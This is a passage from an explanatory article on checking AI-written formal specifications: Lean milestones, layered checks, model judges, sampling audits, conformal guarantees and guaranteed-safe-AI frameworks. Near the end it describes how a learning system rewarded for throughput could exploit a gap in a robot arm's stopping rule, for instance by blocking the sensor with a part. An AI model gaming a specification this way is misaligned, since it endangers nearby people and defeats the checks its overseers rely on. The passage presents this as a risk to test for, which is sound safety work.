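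The team could not review every line, so it divided the proof into about 90 milestones, or one for every 31,000 lines. Each milestone consisted of a Lean statement and the definitions it needed. Mathematicians reviewed these statements in two passes:

- In the first pass, they compared the definitions and the statement with the mathematical sources and with what later milestones needed.
- In the second, they inspected the full form that Lean produces from the statement. It spells out information that the written code leaves implicit, so it can reveal a parameter or an assumption that nobody meant to include.

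A record linked each statement to its source, its intended level of generality and any later revisions. The agents were not allowed to change a statement that the team had frozen. Sometimes an agent got stuck because a frozen statement contained an inconsistency, and mathematicians then corrected the statement and reviewed the affected milestones again. GPT-6-Astra did most of the formalization, and the team used a second model, Fable-5.1, to check the work against the sources.

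A wrong milestone can waste a great deal of work, but it can't make the final theorem false, because Lean checks the whole chain of reasoning. Somebody will often notice the mistake when the next step fails. No later step depends on the final statement, so a mistake there could go unnoticed. The team therefore wrote the final statements in a separate file, using only definitions from Lean's standard mathematical library. A reader can check them without reading the 2.8 million lines, and a program confirms that the theorem proved is the one in that file and that its proof uses only permitted axioms.

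This makes review manageable for one famous theorem with a short statement, but safety specifications are harder to review. Each of the 64 requirements for the dialysis machine, for example, is more like a final theorem than a milestone, because no later step depends on it in a way that would expose an error. The reviewers' work therefore grows with the number of requirements and definitions, even if the proofs are short.

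Readers of such announcements also need to know who checked the statements. Zhang and colleagues note that the published account of another large project, the September 2026 formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, gives less detail about how people and AI divided the work. A passing build doesn't supply this information. A useful account would report who read the final statement and its definitions, and whether they had also written them.

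Collections of theorem statements have the same difficulty as safety specifications because every entry has to be right by itself. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI audit to help with this. The model receives the original paper and the Lean file, along with a prompt that requires the main statements to be equivalent to those in the paper. The prompt also suggests testing special cases of the definitions, or trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorems. These tests can produce evidence that a person can check. If a model proves in Lean that a definition gives the wrong answer for the empty set, a mathematician can confirm the problem in minutes, even without time to read the whole file.

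## Combining the checks and estimating the errors that remain

A solver screen takes seconds and an expert review can take hours, so it makes sense to run the fast checks first and have people review only the formulas that pass. Whoever combines the checks has to decide what to do after each result and estimate how many accepted formulas are still wrong.

### From cheap checks to costly ones

Depending on the result, one can reject the formula and start again, have a model repair it, ask the people who wrote the requirement, or accept it.

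| Step | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parsing and type-checking | An error | Repair, using the error message |
| 2. Solver screens | No run satisfies the formula, or every run does | Reject |
| 2. Solver screens | The trigger can never occur, or other rules imply the formula | Ask, since this may be deliberate |
| 3. Test cases | A wrong verdict on a case | Recheck the expected answer, then repair |
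| 4. Back-translation and a model judge | A difference from the text | Repair a clear slip, otherwise ask |
| 5. Independent formalizations | Two formulas disagree | Ask about a case that separates them |
| 6. Expert review | An open question | Ask |
| 6. Expert review | No objection | Accept |

A repaired formula goes back to step 1, since a repair can break a part that was correct. The number of repairs also needs a limit. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang and colleagues had agents edit Lean statements in response to compiler errors. Of the runs that took one or two steps, 81.3% met the paper's test of faithfulness, compared with 12.0% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps, so the extra steps may not have caused the errors. Still, a long repair history is a good reason to start again or send the formula to a person.

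All four original formulas for the robot arm pass steps 1 and 2. If the tests in step 3 include traces A, B and C, they eliminate every formula except formula 4. Formula 4 could easily pass steps 4 and 5 too, so the question about pressing reset while someone is still nearby might come up only in step 6.

Software can do part of step 5 without asking anyone. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) has several models formalize a text in a version of LTL for finite runs. It computes runs on which the formulas disagree, judges these runs against the text, and gives the models the results so they can revise their formulas. This works if the text settles whether a run is allowed. Otherwise, the system can only pick a reading, and the question should go to the people who wrote the requirement.

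When a proof will depend on the formula, a doubtful result should count as a rejection. Rejecting a faithful formula means making another attempt or using some of an expert's time. If a wrong formula is accepted, engineers may spend weeks proving the wrong thing, and a successful proof won't reveal the mistake. As an invented example, suppose a review takes 1 hour and always finds the error, while accepting a wrong formula wastes the equivalent of 200 hours. Skipping the review is then worthwhile on average only if the chance that the formula is wrong is below 1 in 200.

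Rejections aren't free, though. If most alarms turn out to be false, reviewers may stop taking them seriously.

### When a second check adds nothing

The benefit of a second check depends on which errors it catches. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 specifications, of which 600 are faithful. Two checks each accept 90% of the faithful specifications and 30% of the others.

| Checks | Faithful, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Faithful share of accepted |
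|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60.0% |
| One | 540 | 120 | 81.8% |
| Two, with independent errors | 486 | 36 | 93.1% |
| Two, where the second accepts every wrong specification that the first accepted | 486 | 120 | 80.2% |

In the last row, the second check makes things slightly worse, because it discards 54 faithful specifications and no wrong ones. Each check still accepts 30% of wrong specifications, so measuring them separately would not reveal the problem.

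The second check raises the faithful share only if, among the specifications that passed the first check, it accepts wrong ones less often than faithful ones. In this example, it must accept fewer than 108 of the 120 wrong ones. A user can test this by collecting wrong formulas that the first check accepted and counting how many the second check rejects. Because language models' errors are correlated, multiplying the two error rates will usually underestimate how many wrong specifications pass both checks.

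Zhang and colleagues provide a small real example. One reviewer graded 72 Lean statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted as faithful and found 3 of them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a second judge, accepted all 3 and rejected only 2 statements, both of which the reviewer had found faithful. The numbers are too small to estimate a rate, but the pattern matches the table's last row.

### Measuring a protocol on 400 theorem statements

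This example comes from the later version of *Beyond Compilation*, which covers 227 statements. The June 2026 version covers 400 graduate-level statements, with 100 each from real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. It measures a complete protocol that combines compilation, judging by two models and calibration by people.

An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated each statement into Lean. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then separately graded the translations from 0 to 10. A translation passed if it compiled and both grades were at least 9. Of the 400 translations, 358 (89.5%) compiled and 242 (60.5%) passed.

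Zhang and colleagues then had people review translations on both sides of this line. They also ran the protocol on 100 randomly chosen statements that a different system, Aristotle, had translated.

| Translations reviewed | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, GPT-5.2 agent (random sample) | One | 130 of 133 faithful |
| Accepted, Aristotle | Majority of three | 64 of 69 faithful |
| Compiled but rejected, GPT-5.2 agent (all) | Majority of three | 95 of 114 unfaithful |
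| Compiled but rejected, Aristotle | Majority of three | 17 of 22 unfaithful |

The first two rows together give 194 of 202, which is the study's figure of 96.0%. This is the share of accepted translations that reviewers also judged faithful. It is not the share of all translations that were faithful, or the share of the protocol's verdicts that were right. On the Aristotle sample, which includes rejections, the protocol agreed with the reviewers on 87 of 97 translations (89.7%). The 96.0% figure also leaves out wrong rejections. Reviewers judged 24 of the 136 rejected translations in the last two rows to be faithful (17.6%).

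If the results from the audited samples hold for all of the agent's compiled translations, the protocol accepted about 92% of the faithful ones and 5% of the wrong ones. This is much better than the 90% and 30% in the invented example, but about 5 of the 242 accepted statements are probably wrong.

These estimates depend on the reviewers being right, and in the later version they were wrong at least once. A translation about infinite series assumed absolute convergence, which the textbook did not. Both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted it, and a later check in Lean exposed the error. The majority rule also hides a lot of disagreement. In that version, the majority found 44 of 46 accepted Aristotle translations faithful, but only 32 of the 44 that all three reviewers graded received at least 9 from each of them. Two of these three reviewers also co-wrote the paper, although they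 graded without seeing the judges' verdicts.

### Rejections of a stronger model's translations

The share of rejections that are false alarms depends on how often the translator makes mistakes. If 950 of the 1,000 invented specifications were faithful instead of 600, the first check would reject 95 faithful ones and 35 wrong ones. False alarms would make up 73% of its rejections, up from 18%, although the check had not changed.

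Zhang and colleagues observed that GPT-5.2's rejections were less often correct when it graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Human reviewers had confirmed 53 of 64 rejections of the older agent's translations. For the newer models, other AI models reviewed GPT-5.2's 54 rejections and judged only 4 to be translation errors. This may be an undercount, since no humans made this second assessment and one of the reviewing models was Opus 5.5 itself. Counting every translation that either reviewing model flagged at any stage raises the share of correct rejections to only about 15%.

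Some of these false alarms can be identified without human judgment. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean could prove the two equivalent. Another 11 of the 50 false alarms involved defects in the English statements. One exercise placed a necessary condition on the wrong topological space. GPT-5.2 sometimes penalized literal translations of such statements and sometimes translations that corrected them.

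When a check rejects a strong model's formula, that should prompt a question or a second look rather than an automatic repair, which might replace a correct formula with a wrong one. If the natural-language text is defective, only the people who wrote it can decide whether the formula should follow the text or correct it.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate how many accepted specifications are wrong is to have experts thoroughly check a random sample. If a share p of all accepted specifications is wrong, the probability of finding no errors in a random sample of n from a large collection is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, so if the sample contains no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3/n, so showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 specifications without an error.

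If the 300 contain one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Correcting that specification doesn't lower the limit, because the sample represents all the specifications that nobody examined.

Estimating the error rate from a reviewed sample works even if many specifications are wrong for the same reason, unlike the calculation for two independent checks. It requires only that the sample is random and that reviewers recognize errors. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 specifications shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2%.

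The result applies only to the population sampled. Saha and colleagues had four translators formalize short instructions, averaging 9 words, and sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words. All four formulas allowed the same behaviour for 86.7% of the instructions but only 25.0% of the laws, so someone who audited the short instructions would learn little about the laws. A new model, prompt or vocabulary also creates a new population.

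A low error rate may not be enough for a machine that has to satisfy many requirements. If each of the dialysis machine's 64 requirements had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be 47%. With so few requirements, reviewing all of them is better than sampling.

### What ConformalNL2LTL guarantees

Another approach, *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is designed to achieve a success rate chosen in advance. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's uncertain answers into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The paper applies this method to instructions for delivery robots, such as "Never pick up crate 8".

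The system builds an LTL formula one operator or symbol at a time:

1. GPT-4o suggests the next piece ten times. The share of suggestions that agree on a piece serves as the model's confidence in it.
2. The system keeps every piece whose share reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the system adds it to the formula.
3. If several remain, DeepSeek-V3 goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps only the pieces that both models support.
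4. If several still remain, a user chooses. If the right piece isn't among them, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

The researchers set the threshold using 200 calibration instructions with known correct formulas. For each instruction, they record the lowest share that either model gave to any correct piece. To guarantee 95%, they set the threshold low enough to keep every correct piece for at least 191 of the 200 instructions.

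The theorem then states that the finished formula is equivalent to the instruction with a probability of at least 95%. In tests with targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the success rates were 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. The two slight shortfalls could be due to chance in tests of this size. At the 99% target, users had to help with 4% of the formulas, compared with 36.5% without a second model.

The guarantee has three assumptions:

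- *New instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration instructions.* Calibration on delivery tasks guarantees nothing for the robot arm's stopping rule.
- *The calibration formulas are right.* One instruction told the robot to stay out of region 5 until it reached street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. It doesn't settle whether the delivery may begin before the robot reaches street 4. The researchers chose the reading in which it may. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the later user reads such sentences differently.
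- *The user always picks the right piece when the system offers it.* This can mean choosing between temporal operators, which people often misread.

Even if all three hold, the guarantee is an average over many instructions, not a probability for one formula that someone has examined. It also covers two kinds of failure. A stopped translation does little harm, but if the models confidently agree on a wrong piece, the system adds it without asking anyone. The guarantee limits only the total, so it doesn't show how many failures are wrong pieces added unnoticed.

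The number of calibration instructions also limits how strong a guarantee the method can give. With 200, the highest useful guarantee is about 99.5%. A 99.9% guarantee would require at least 999 instructions with correct formulas.

### What to report

A reader can judge a claim such as "we validated the specification" only if it comes with the exact source text and the assumptions used. A reworded source may already contain a decision about what the original means, and a verdict like those of Feng and colleagues holds only under its assumptions.

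If an instruction still has more than one possible reading, the report should list them all, even though the formula uses only one. Saha and colleagues found that existing benchmarks often omit these alternatives. For example, "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places, may or may not forbid visiting AP2 before AP1. The researchers removed 60 pairs, or 31%, from two benchmarks because such readings led to different formulas.

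Every percentage needs a clear description of what it counts. Patel and colleagues count a formalization as correct only if it compiles and is faithful. Under the protocol for the 400 statements, the pass rate was 60.5% of all translations, or 67.6% of those that compiled. *NEUROSTAR* reports success on 89 of 106 driving laws (84%), but success here means only that the formulas met a necessary condition for correctness, so some of the 89 may still be wrong.

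A report on the robot arm could look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source text | The factory's original sentence and its version number |
| Formula and definitions | Formula 5; `stopped` means that no part of the arm is moving |
| Assumptions | A reset counts only when nobody is near. The factory decided this, and the text doesn't mention it. |
| Checks run | Steps 1 to 6. Trace D led to one change, and all the steps then ran again. |
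| Shared models | One model wrote the formula and half the tests. A model from another company judged the formula. |
| Unresolved readings | Does the operator count as a person? |
| Audit | Two engineers who had not written the formula reviewed it. There was no random sample, so no error rate is available. |

The unresolved question should hold up acceptance, because the answer may decide whether the reset button can work at all under formula 5.

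## Specifications about the physical world

Suppose the factory answers every open question about the stopping rule and settles on formula 5:

`G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped AND (stopped W (reset AND NOT near))))`

The stopping rule's formula constrains only three symbols, and a sensor, a motor controller and a button determine when each is true. The rule is about people and a moving arm, but the verifier handles only the symbols, whereas it can work directly with the lists that a sorting function's specification describes. Someone has to make the symbols match what happens on the factory floor, and a proof can't show that they did this correctly.

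### The specification in guaranteed safe AI

In guaranteed safe AI, a framework from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model predicts the outcomes of an AI system's actions, the safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier checks the system against both. Without a world model, a specification could only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, for example by requiring a motor command to be zero. Requiring that a robot arm hit nobody is a condition on outcomes, so it needs a model of how arms and people move.

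Under the framework, the specification should also reflect the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should allow for more possibilities than can occur.

An imperfect world model can still support a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if ε is one in a million and each step lasts a tenth of a second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 steps and the bound is about 75%. The bound assumes that the specification is right, so a mistake in it is an additional risk.

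Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Natural-language text that a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties |
| 4 | Formulas in which neural networks link some human concepts to physical states |
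| 5 | Formulas built from parts that AI wrote and people audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context |

The stopping rule is at level 3 if an engineer writes it, and at level 5 if a language model writes it and people audit it. Level 5 therefore depends on how well people can audit formulas.

The paper discusses several ways to obtain a specification:

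- *Learn it from data.* Reward learning infers what people want from their choices or feedback. But even unlimited data usually fits several different answers, and the learned function is hard to inspect.
- *Make it conservative.* A condition can be sufficient for safety without being necessary. One example is that the system has no incentive to influence anything outside its task.
- *Specify the whole system.* It is hard to define what it means for a vision network to recognize pedestrians correctly, but easier to define a collision for the whole car.
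- *Use several specifications.* If no single one is adequate, the system can be required to satisfy a set of them, or a probability distribution over them.
- *Get help from AI.* Models can propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases on which two candidates differ.

### The dispute over physical safety

Critics of the framework, including people who have worked on formal methods, doubt that anyone can specify and prove a nontrivial physical safety property. They also object that advocates use examples from closed, well-understood domains to argue that the framework is feasible, but talk about powerful general AI to argue that it is important. One critic asked for a specification that would stop an AI system from exploiting human psychology.

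In a published reply, a defender argues that the framework doesn't need to formalize human values. In a given context, it can be enough to define which states the system must not enter. The specification doesn't even have to define safety if there is a cautious backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that the main controller stays within the states from which the backup can recover. For the robot arm, engineers could prove that it always moves slowly enough for the brake to stop it before it reaches anyone. The defender concedes that natural language is too open a domain and that the framework is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, and suggests applying it to electrical grids and supply chains instead.

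The two sides also disagree about machines that synthesize DNA. Critics say that predicting whether a sequence is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. One answer is to check only whether any of a virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell. Another is to have the machine make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved.

A specification based on the first answer needs accurate biology, and it would miss toxins, which can do harm without infecting a cell. One based on the second is easy to formalize, but it leaves the board to judge what is dangerous and rejects every harmless sequence the board has not yet approved. Replacing a property that nobody can specify with a narrower one is a reasonable strategy for a machine with a narrow job, but it doesn't answer the question about human psychology.

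Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But this argument supports only the world model, since a system may predict perfectly what will happen without anyone having decided which outcomes are acceptable. They argue more convincingly that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do.

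### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through a £59m programme, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The page lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them marked active. Two of the active projects have "specification" languages in their titles.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme, which began in 2024, cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because ordinary frontier models seemed likely to acquire the same abilities soon. Ammann reports in the programme's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18m set aside for that phase went to tools for modelling and verification.

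Ammann, who directs the programme, argues that when AI systems do most of the proving, trust depends on the specifications and their assumptions. The programme therefore seeks tools that help people put unstated knowledge into words and show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Its interests also include how people with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification. These are goals, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

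One kind of specification the programme aims to support limits the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This comparison is attractive because it excludes harm that would have occurred anyway. But "doing nothing" needs a specification too. If a robot arm is holding a heavy part above someone's hand, doing nothing could mean continuing to hold the part or cutting the power, which might drop it.

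The programme's first focus is cybersecurity, which ARIA chose partly because the threat is urgent and feedback is faster in information technology. In 2025, the programme's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Firewall specifications also have the advantage of describing data packets, which software can read exactly. Physical applications take more preparation. For example, one team ARIA describes interviewed more than 80 professionals in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

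### A correct formula with a misread sensor

For the robot arm, suppose a programmer defines `near` as `reading < 2`, but the sensor reports centimetres. A person standing 1.5 m away gives a reading of 150, so `near` is false. Formula 5 is as good as before, but the rule takes effect only if someone is less than 2 cm from the sensor. Most checks can find this mistake only if someone gives them information from outside the formula:

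| Check | What it needs to find the unit error |
|---|---|
| Parsing and type-checking | Types that include units |
| Solver screens | The sensor's range, as a domain constraint |
| Back-translation or a model judge | The definition of `near` and the sensor's manual |
| Test cases | Raw readings instead of values for `near` |
| Independent formalizations | Separate definitions of `near`, not only separate formulas |
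| Expert review | A reviewer who knows the sensor's units and reads the definition |

Engineers can easily improve the solver screen by adding the sensor's range to the domain constraints. If the sensor can measure only distances from 5 cm to 500 cm, the constraint is `5 ≤ reading ≤ 500`. The condition `reading < 2` then has no solution, so the query for dead triggers flags the rule. But if the sensor can measure 1 cm, the condition has a solution and the query misses the mistake. A more dependable test is to put a dummy 1.5 m from the arm and check whether `near` becomes true.

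Language models also make grounding mistakes earlier, when they choose which of a system's symbols a phrase refers to. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." The robot's vocabulary has `backpack` and `loading_dock`, but not `bookbag` or `shipping`. The paper's system, also called GinSign, first chooses an action, such as `deliver`, and then chooses among the objects and places that fit it. The table compares it with an earlier system, Lang2LTL.

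| System and measure | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL, right logical structure | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lang2LTL, right structure and symbols | 73.6% | 59.0% | 38.8% |
| GinSign, right logical structure | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GinSign, right structure and symbols | 98.3% | 93.4% | 95.0% |

A study that scored only the logical structure would have found no difference between the two systems. GinSign's own results were weaker in a domain it was not trained on. Its accuracy in choosing symbols stayed at 94% or more, but its F1 score fell to 51–87% for actions and 61–68% for objects and places. This gap probably means that it often got the rarer symbols wrong.

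GinSign connects words to symbols but doesn't connect those symbols to sensor data, so choosing `backpack` correctly doesn't help if the camera misidentifies a toolbox as a backpack. English and colleagues also leave numbers and time limits to future work, so GinSign doesn't cover the stopping rule's 2 m and 0.5 s.

### Spacecraft requirements

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested a translator called Req2LTL on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. One system turns the spacecraft or its solar panels towards the Sun, and the other controls the thrusters. A language model breaks each requirement into a tree of conditions, time relations and basic statements, and fixed rules turn the tree into LTL. With GPT-4o, 88.4% of the formulas matched the experts' references, compared with 43.8% when GPT-4o translated the requirements directly.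 When translating directly, GPT-4o still recovered 98.5% of the basic statements, so most of its mistakes were in how it combined them.

The 88.4% figure doesn't cover requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within 5 seconds, although physical safety often depends on them. Ma and colleagues excluded these requirements because LTL can't express them, and they would have had to exclude the stopping rule for the same reason.

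The references may also be wrong. In one requirement, a navigation system that is using two inertial units must average their readings, "unless the system switches to single module or GPS signal is restored". The reference has this structure:

`G(dual → (average U (single OR gps)))`

The U is the same mistake as in formula 2 for the robot arm, because a flight on which both units keep working and GPS never returns would violate the reference but not the requirement. GPT-4o's formula, which the paper counts as wrong, allows that flight:

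`G((dual AND NOT single AND NOT gps) → average)`

Two annotators independently translated every requirement, and a senior engineer reviewed the results, so the 88.4% is better read as agreement with careful experts than as the share of formulas that faithfully capture the requirements.

### Six models and 15 requirements

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) used 15 requirements from seven real specification documents. Six models translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. The share judged correct ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The published rates imply that 114 formulas were judged wrong, but a few of these may be faithful, because the researchers also counted some matters of style as errors, such as defining a symbol that the formula doesn't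 use.

More important for safety, Newcomb and Ochoa found 23 errors that could make a formula true when the system violates the requirement. The clearest example comes from a requirement that allows operators to override an automatic mode manually except under two conditions, EMCON and HERO. In military usage, both restrict radio emissions, and HERO does so because emissions can set off munitions. GPT-5 mini's formula was, in effect:

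`G((automatic AND NOT emcon AND NOT hero) → next moment: override_permitted)`

This formula requires the system to permit an override when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid one when either does. Only 5 of the 30 attempts at this requirement were correct, and four of the six models failed all five times. The formula would pass the solver screens, and its back-translation sounds much like the original requirement. A single reject test, in which the system permits an override under HERO, exposes the mistake.

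### Requirements that never become formulas

A requirement can also go missing before anyone writes a formula. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview descriptions of three situations in which robots work with people: a coffee delivery, a user who needs things carried, and a factory pipeline. The model had to extract the requirements, decide which ones the formal model could express, and translate those into queries for the verification tool UPPAAL.

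The researchers had written 71 requirements by hand, and the model missed 28 of them. In the user-guided scenario, it missed the constraints on battery charge and human fatigue. It also invented plausible requirements that the description didn't mention, such as a safe following distance. The usual checks on a formula can't reveal a missing requirement, because there is no formula to check. A reviewer has to search the description for sentences that led to no requirement.

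Of the 71 requirements, 19 could not be verified at all, for example because the formal model cannot represent physical damage. Even with a proof of the other 52, these 19 would depend on other safety measures.

The model wrote 72 queries, of which 95.8% compiled, and the paper counts 77.8% as correct. Only 25 of these correct queries matched the references exactly, and a model judge, apparently the same Gemini model, approved the other 31. The judge approved all 25 queries it reviewed in the factory scenario, but only 6 of 19 in the other two scenarios. People would have to review the factory queries to find out whether they were better or the judge was more lenient.

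Each stage started from correct, hand-written input, so these figures don't include mistakes carried over from earlier stages. Multiplying the success rates of the three stages suggests that fewer than half of the original requirements would become correct queries.

Tagliaferro and colleagues observe that existing approaches offer only "limited support" for checking whether formal properties capture the intent of the original description. They aim to close this gap, but much of it remains because they rely on a model judge.

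### Simulators and recordings as sources of expected answers

A test for a sorting function has an exact expected answer, but the expected answer for a physical system often depends on what would happen next, which engineers get from a simulator or a recording.

The stopping rule allows the arm half a second to stop for a person 2 m away. Whether that is enough depends on speeds that aren't in the rule. Suppose the tip of the arm moves towards the person at up to 2 m/s, and the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. In half a second, they come at most 1.8 m closer, so the arm stops with at least 20 cm to spare.

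If the sensor takes another 0.1 s to report the person, the distance closes by 2.16 m and the arm hits them. Formula 5 still holds, because its half second starts when `near` becomes true, not when the person crosses the 2 m line. A simulator without the sensor delay would label this case safe. An admit test based on that label, like every other check that used the same simulator, would then support the wrong conclusion.

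Recordings avoid some of these errors but have others. If the same sensor records where people stood and computes `near`, the test can't reveal that sensor's blind spots. The expected answers need to come from another source, such as a ceiling camera or marks on the floor.

People who formalize traffic law, like the researchers who used the Texas traffic rules, could run their formulas on recorded driving. If a formula for a safe following distance flags nearly every driver, the formula may be too restrictive, or most drivers may be breaking the law. Someone who knows the law would have to judge the flagged cases, because the recordings alone don't show which explanation is right.

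A driver may also break one rule to keep a more important one, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest a "rulebook" for self-driving cars, where some rules have priority over others. Testing such a rulebook requires cases where two rules conflict, because testing each rule alone doesn't show which one has priority.

### Dangerous cases are rare

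Recordings of normal operation contain few dangerous moments. Suppose people come within 2 m of the arm 20 times per shift, and in one of every thousand such approaches the operator presses reset while the person is still there. The factory would have to record 50 shifts, on average, to capture one such case.

Zero failures in a large recording can also prove less than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But by the rule of thumb for random samples, the 95% upper limit is about three per million, and the confidence that the rate is below one per million is only about 63%. Both figures also assume that future driving resembles the test, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers may become more aggressive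 once they are used to such cars.

Solvers do better here because they work from the formula, without a case having to occur first. A solver finds the early reset as easily as a normal stop. But it can find only cases that the formula's variables can describe. If the formula represents a person as a single distance, no query will produce a child crawling under the sensor's beam.

For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs. A monitor checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over with a smaller set of core safety rules. The guarantee is conditional on the world model, and the monitor checks part of that condition, so critics seem mistaken when they object that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Their objection does show that the word "guaranteed" can mislead people who don't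 read the conditions.

### Words without an agreed boundary

The 2 m limit is precise, though it may be wrong. Many safety requirements, however, use vague words like "harm", and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether some cases count as harm. The intended set of behaviours then has no clear boundary, so no formula can match it exactly.

A checker can still handle part of the problem by sorting cases into acceptable, unacceptable and disputed, and requiring the formula to reject the last two. Admit and reject tests then work as usual for the clear cases. The formula will be too restrictive, which is tolerable when refusing does little harm, as when a robot arm stops unnecessarily, but not for a system that recommends medical treatment, because withholding treatment can also do harm.

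At level 4, a neural network determines what counts as harm, and the formula uses its output as a symbol. A solver can check the logic around the symbol but usually not whether the network's output is correct. Two formulas with the same `harm` symbol can be equivalent even if the network is wrong in half of all cases. The network needs a separate test on cases that people have judged, and the results should identify which cases are disputed.

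People who want a precise specification may replace harm with something measurable, such as the force of a collision. This makes the formula easier to check, but none of the checks shows whether the measure still tracks harm. For example, a force limit suitable for an arm may be far too high for an eye.

### Systems that search for gaps

Under Goodhart's law, a measure can match people's judgement closely in normal use but stop matching it once a system optimizes for the measure. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that specifications may have to be highly accurate, especially for systems that are good at planning.

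Formula 1 for the robot arm is a simple example:

`G(near → F[0,0.5] stopped)`

An engineer who reads the formula as "stop when someone is near" will build a controller that stops the arm and waits. But the formula requires only one stopped moment in every half second. If stopping and restarting takes a tenth of a second, a learning system rewarded for the number of parts it moves can keep the arm working about 80% of the time with a person beside it.

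Tests on the engineer's controller would never reveal the gap in the specification, because that controller doesn't use it. An error rate measured on ordinary behaviour therefore gives little assurance about a system optimized against the specification. A better test is to train a controller against the specification in simulation and have people watch what it does. A solver can also search for the permitted run in which the arm moves most while someone is near.

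Neither method finds problems caused by something the model leaves out. Under formula 5, the arm can't restart while `near` is true. A system trained to restart sooner might learn to hold a large part in front of the sensor, which makes `near` false while someone is still close to the arm. If the simulator doesn't include the arm blocking the sensor, this behaviour will first appear in the factory.

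Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, after which it gains nothing by optimizing further. This reduces the system's incentive to exploit the safety rule itself, but a separate reward, such as one for the number of parts moved, can still push the system towards behaviour the rule fails to cover.

### Sixty-four requirements at once

The earlier calculation for the dialysis machine's 64 requirements assumed that each formula had a 1% chance of being wrong. The table adds two lower error rates, again with independent errors:

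| Each formula faithful | All 64 faithful |
|---|---|
| 99% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 94% |
| 99.984% | 99% |

In the last row, at most about one formula in 6,400 can be wrong. To show an error rate that low with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to check about 19,000 randomly chosen specifications and find no mistakes.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because requirements share symbols. If 30 requirements use a wrong definition of `near`, all 30 are wrong. For the same average number of wrong formulas, shared errors make it more likely that the whole set is faithful, but when it isn't, many more formulas are wrong. An hour spent checking a widely used definition is therefore probably worth more than an hour checking any single formula.

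Faithful formulas can also conflict with one another. With 64 requirements, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unintended interaction, there would be about two such interactions on average, and only a 13% chance of none. Most pairs may be unrelated, but groups of three could also interact, and there are 41,664 of them.

For example, suppose the factory adds a rule that the arm must put any hot part in the cooling tray within 10 seconds. This rule and formula 5 may both be faithful. The solver finds them consistent, since both hold if nobody comes near. But if a person walks up while the arm is holding a hot part and stays there for a minute, the arm can't obey both rules.

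The realizability check finds this conflict because it allows for anything people might do. It can't determine what the arm should do with the hot part. The factory has to answer that question too, and nobody reviewing either rule alone would have thought to ask it.

### Narrow machines and open-ended claims

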